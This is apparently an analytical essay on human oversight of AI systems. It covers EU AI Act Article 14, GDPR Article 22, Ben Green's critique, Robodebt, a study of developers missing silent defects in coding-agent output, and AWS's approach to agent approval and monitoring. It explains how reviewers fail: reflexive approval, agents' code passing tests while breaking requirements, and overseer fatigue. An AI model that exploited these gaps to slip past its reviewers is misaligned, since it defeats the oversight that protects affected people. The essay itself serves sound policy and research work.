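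### What the law assumes

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system (European Commission, *Article 14*, current as of July 2026). They must also be able to stay aware of a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

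These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. According to the European Commission's timeline, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules. The listed uses include hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and the products include medical devices and machinery, according to the National Law Review. Annex III also covers systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits, so an aid like the one in Novak's case would be high-risk. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, such as choosing targets.

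The Act assumes that a person with the right information, controls and awareness will notice when the system is wrong. It does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Awareness alone seems to be weak protection, since general warnings about AI mistakes had mixed effects in experiments.

A developer can add a warning to the screen, but the agency using the system decides how many claims a caseworker must close each day. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The Act does separately require organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority, and to support them. Regulators may struggle to enforce these rules. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional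 compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. Proving that automation bias caused a particular wrong decision would also require showing what the reviewer would have decided without the aid, which institutions rarely record.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The article does not say that the second person must use different evidence or work without seeing the first person's conclusion, although "separately" suggests independent checks. Two officers who compared Robert Dillon's photograph with the same footage could both have found the likeness convincing. The two-person rule also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate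 under EU or national law, so it might not cover police searches like the one in Dillon's case.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

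This rule gives institutions a reason to add a reviewer just to avoid it. Guidance from European data protection authorities therefore says that token review does not count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender refuses the loan.

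The right to contest a decision is especially useful against a premise error. Novak knows from her own life, rather than from the agency's file, that she has never worked in a warehouse. The caseworker could have got that evidence by asking her before stopping the benefit.

### Ben Green's objection

In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made by an algorithm alone, some required that officials be free to override the algorithm, and others called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that most people cannot carry out the oversight these policies require, citing experiments similar to those on automation bias.

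He also argued that the policies can do harm, because the promise of a reviewer makes a flawed system look acceptable. The four-premise argument compares an AI system that has a reviewer with the same system without one, but an agency often has to decide whether to use the system at all. Suppose caseworkers get 4% of claims wrong without an AI system. The agency buys one that gets 10% wrong, and reviewers correct half of its errors. The agency now gets 5% of claims wrong, which is more than before. If it bought the system only because review was promised, that promise left claimants worse off.

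Green is also concerned about blame, because a company can sell a poor tool and an agency can adopt it, and both can then point to the official who approved the result. Something similar happened after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in March 2018. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had neglected her job, but decades of research had shown that people do this kind of job badly. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

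Green proposes to replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for a given decision and give evidence that any human review it plans will work. It could adopt the algorithm only if its justification was then approved through democratic review. The agency could no longer answer doubts about the algorithm just by promising that a person will check the results.

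### Replies to the objection

One reply is that institutions can design better reviews and test them. The assistant for court attorneys in Los Angeles made law students more accurate, and hospital staff who had to type in a patient's details placed fewer orders for the wrong patient. These results weaken the claim that people cannot review decisions effectively, at least where the reviewer has something specific to check and the evidence to check it. They are consistent with Green's proposal that agencies provide evidence of this kind.

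Human review has purposes besides catching errors. A claimant may need someone who can explain the decision, listen to her and change it. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on oversight for usually focusing on the professional who uses the system, when it also matters whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. This is a good argument for allowing appeals to a human, but a weaker one for having someone approve every recommendation beforehand, since the claimant never meets that person. However, appeals protect only the people who use them, and most defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases never respond.

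Removing reviewers may be worse than keeping imperfect ones. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared people's annual income in tax records with the fortnightly earnings they had reported when claiming benefits. It often assumed they had earned the same amount every fortnight, which was false for many people with irregular work. Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies, but the scheme largely automated this work and left people to disprove their debts. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

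Human review might not have prevented this, because averaging income was official policy and staff had sometimes used it before. But if staff had been required to obtain payslips before sending each demand, they would have seen how often the assumption failed, and they could not have sent nearly as many letters.

The Australian case doesn't refute Green, because he does not recommend leaving flawed algorithms to run unsupervised. The remaining dispute is over what to do when nobody knows whether a review works. Green's answer seems right for a new tool that can take away someone's income, because the agency can keep its existing process until it has evidence. If the tool is already in use, though, removing the reviewers first would let through the errors they do catch. Democratic approval also has a weakness, since legislators who approve an aid because it scored well against the agency's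 own records inherit any false premise in those records.

### Overseeing a coding agent

Oversight is harder when an AI agent does a long piece of work, because the reviewer has to judge the finished product and may not have followed any of the steps that produced it. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, experienced developers often treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Researchers know little about how people oversee agents at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most studies of oversight are either controlled experiments on artificial tasks or largely conceptual.

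In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task and code that visibly failed the automatic tests for another. Its code for the remaining task had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the tests but broke a requirement. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

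In one task, for example, the program had to total a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the error. A participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

Participants corrected the silent defect in 27.8% of tasks in the first round and 51.4% in the second.

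| Silent-defect tasks in which the participant | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did any check beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Corrected the defect | 10 | 18 |

Between the rounds, participants saw how well their first three solutions had performed. In the second round, they checked about as often but targeted their checks better and understood the results better. When their own check exposed the defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 tasks in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. Only the increases in recognising and correcting defects were statistically significant.

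The feedback probably helped, but no group did both rounds without it, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Participants also learned from the feedback that the tasks contained hidden defects, and one said afterwards, "That made me think there might be a trap". Developers don't get this hint when their agent's mistakes surface months later or never.

Seeing a failure may also have made participants more careful, though perhaps only briefly. They corrected 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

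Participants usually did not realize when they had missed the defect. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their results did not significantly change their confidence in the next round.

The defects that participants missed were errors in a conclusion, in this case the code. Participants had the full list of requirements and could run the code as often as they liked. If the list had been wrong, checking the code against it more carefully would not have revealed the error.

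### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who supervises an agent needs to know the work, pay attention and keep track of what the agent is doing. But as the agent takes over the work, she gets less practice at it, and long sessions of approving its actions tire her. Her approvals may also become training data. If she is tired and approves whatever sounds confident, training agents to win her approval could make them even harder to oversee.

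This position paper extends Bainbridge's 1983 argument to AI agents. Some of its evidence is weak, such as an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Stronger evidence of lost skill comes from Polish colonoscopy clinics. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that, after the clinics introduced AI, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could have contributed. In the coding experiment, people who often used agents were not significantly better or worse at correcting silent defects, although a difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 36.

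Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want to keep human oversight, but with developers and employers treating the reviewer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. They suggest that reviewers regularly do the work without AI, rotate between tasks and have no stake in approving the result. At important moments, the screen could display the question "What assumption does this approval rest on?" This would direct the reviewer's attention to the premise, but the reviewer would still need a way to test it.

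They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They answer the suggestion that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary by arguing that nobody has yet demonstrated this, and that preference-based training depends on approvals from the same tired reviewers.

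### Amazon's case against repeated approval

Amazon, which sells tools for running AI agents, also objects to requiring human approval for every action. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from its cloud division AWS, warns that such approval becomes "reflexive rather than deliberate" and shifts liability to reviewers "who have been placed in a position to fail". Green makes a similar complaint about blame. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, said that these reviewers start well but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", according to the technology news site The Next Web. He wants the person who deploys an agent to remain responsible for what it does, whether or not they approved each step.

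AWS recommends keeping human approval for actions with serious consequences, such as moving money or changing important data, and using fixed controls outside the agent to limit what it can access and do in other cases. An organisation would record the agent's recommendations, the person's decisions and the outcomes, and give the agent more freedom as the agent's record improved.

This plan is sensible, but it could reward reflexive approval. AWS says that an organisation can relax prior approval when the data show "sustained alignment". If reviewers approve by reflex, their decisions will match the agent's recommendations almost perfectly, and the agent will seem reliable enough to act without prior approval. The organisation can tell the difference only by checking what happened after the decisions and looking for errors that nobody reported.

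In December 2026 AWS launched Greenlight, a service that turns a company's rules into mathematical statements and checks an agent's actions against them. Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued that even a 0.1% error rate is too high for long tasks, because over 1,000 steps it leaves only about a 35% chance of success. The figure is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, if the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task.

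Fatigue does not affect a check of this kind, and it could stop an agent from making any payment over a set limit. But proving that an action follows the rules does not prove that the data behind it are true. An agent that stopped Novak's benefit would have followed every rule about income. Greenlight also drafts rules from a company's own procedures, so it could turn an outdated procedure into a rule and enforce it without exception.

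Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported a series of failures on Amazon's retail website, including one linked to inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old internal wiki. Amazon responded by having senior engineers review more of the changes made with AI, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. This fits its policy of reserving human approval for actions with serious consequences. However, the reviews may not prevent a similar failure if the engineers check only whether a change follows from the information, and not how old the information is.

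### What an organisation would have to measure

An agency should check a random sample of cases against evidence outside the file before it claims that its review works. Suppose it samples 500 of the aid's recommendations, including those that caseworkers overrode, and phones the employer in each case. If 5% of the recommendations were wrong, it will find about 25 errors. If caseworkers had caught 15 of them, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 77%. At 20 minutes each, the calls take about 167 hours. The same sample also gives the rate at which caseworkers override correct recommendations.

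If the aid is wrong once in 200 cases, finding 25 errors takes 5,000 calls and nearly 1,700 hours. Planting errors takes much less work, but the agency still needs some outside checks to find the kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. It should report the catch rate separately for each kind of error, because an overall rate of 60% could mean that caseworkers catch nearly all the wrong sums and none of the merged records.

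The agency also needs to compare reviewed decisions with those made by the aid alone and those made by caseworkers without the aid. It could randomly assign claims to caseworkers who see the aid's recommendation and caseworkers who do not, and record the aid's own decision on every claim. The agency could use the first comparison to see whether reviewers improve on the aid's decisions, and the second to answer Green's question of whether it should be using the aid.

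Between audits, the agency can look for warning signs that take less work to collect. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest tracking how long reviews take, how often reviewers override the system and whether they ask for more evidence when the stakes rise. In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. But finding and fixing a defect takes time, which may explain some of the difference, and a falling override rate may only mean that the aid has improved. Such tracking is also a form of surveillance, and it can stop working once people know about it, because a caseworker whose manager questions short reviews can leave the file open without reading it.

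The table lists the main claims an agency might make about its review and the evidence each would need.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch the aid's errors | Catch rate for each kind of error, including premise errors | Number of overrides |
| Review does more good than harm | Wrongful override rate, and the cost of each kind of mistake | Catch rate alone |
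| The aid and reviewer together improve on the old process | A random comparison with staff working without the aid | Accuracy compared with the aid alone |
| Reviewers can stop a bad decision | Tests in which they have to obtain evidence and halt a case | A written right to override |
| Claimants can get errors corrected | Share of known errors that appeals put right, and how long this takes | Number of appeals |

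Reviewers should take these tests with their normal caseload, including late in the day, because a catch rate measured in a quiet training room is a poor predictor of how many errors a reviewer will catch with thirty claims left to close. The agency also has to repeat the tests when the aid changes. An update that removes most of the obvious mistakes would make the aid more accurate, but it could lower the reviewers' catch rate because the remaining errors would be harder to spot.

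The agency should decide before the test what result would count as failure. With the costs in the earlier example, review is worth doing only if it catches more than 10% of the aid's errors. If caseworkers catch only 5% in the test, the agency could give them the original payroll returns and test again, or stop using the aid for decisions to withdraw a benefit.
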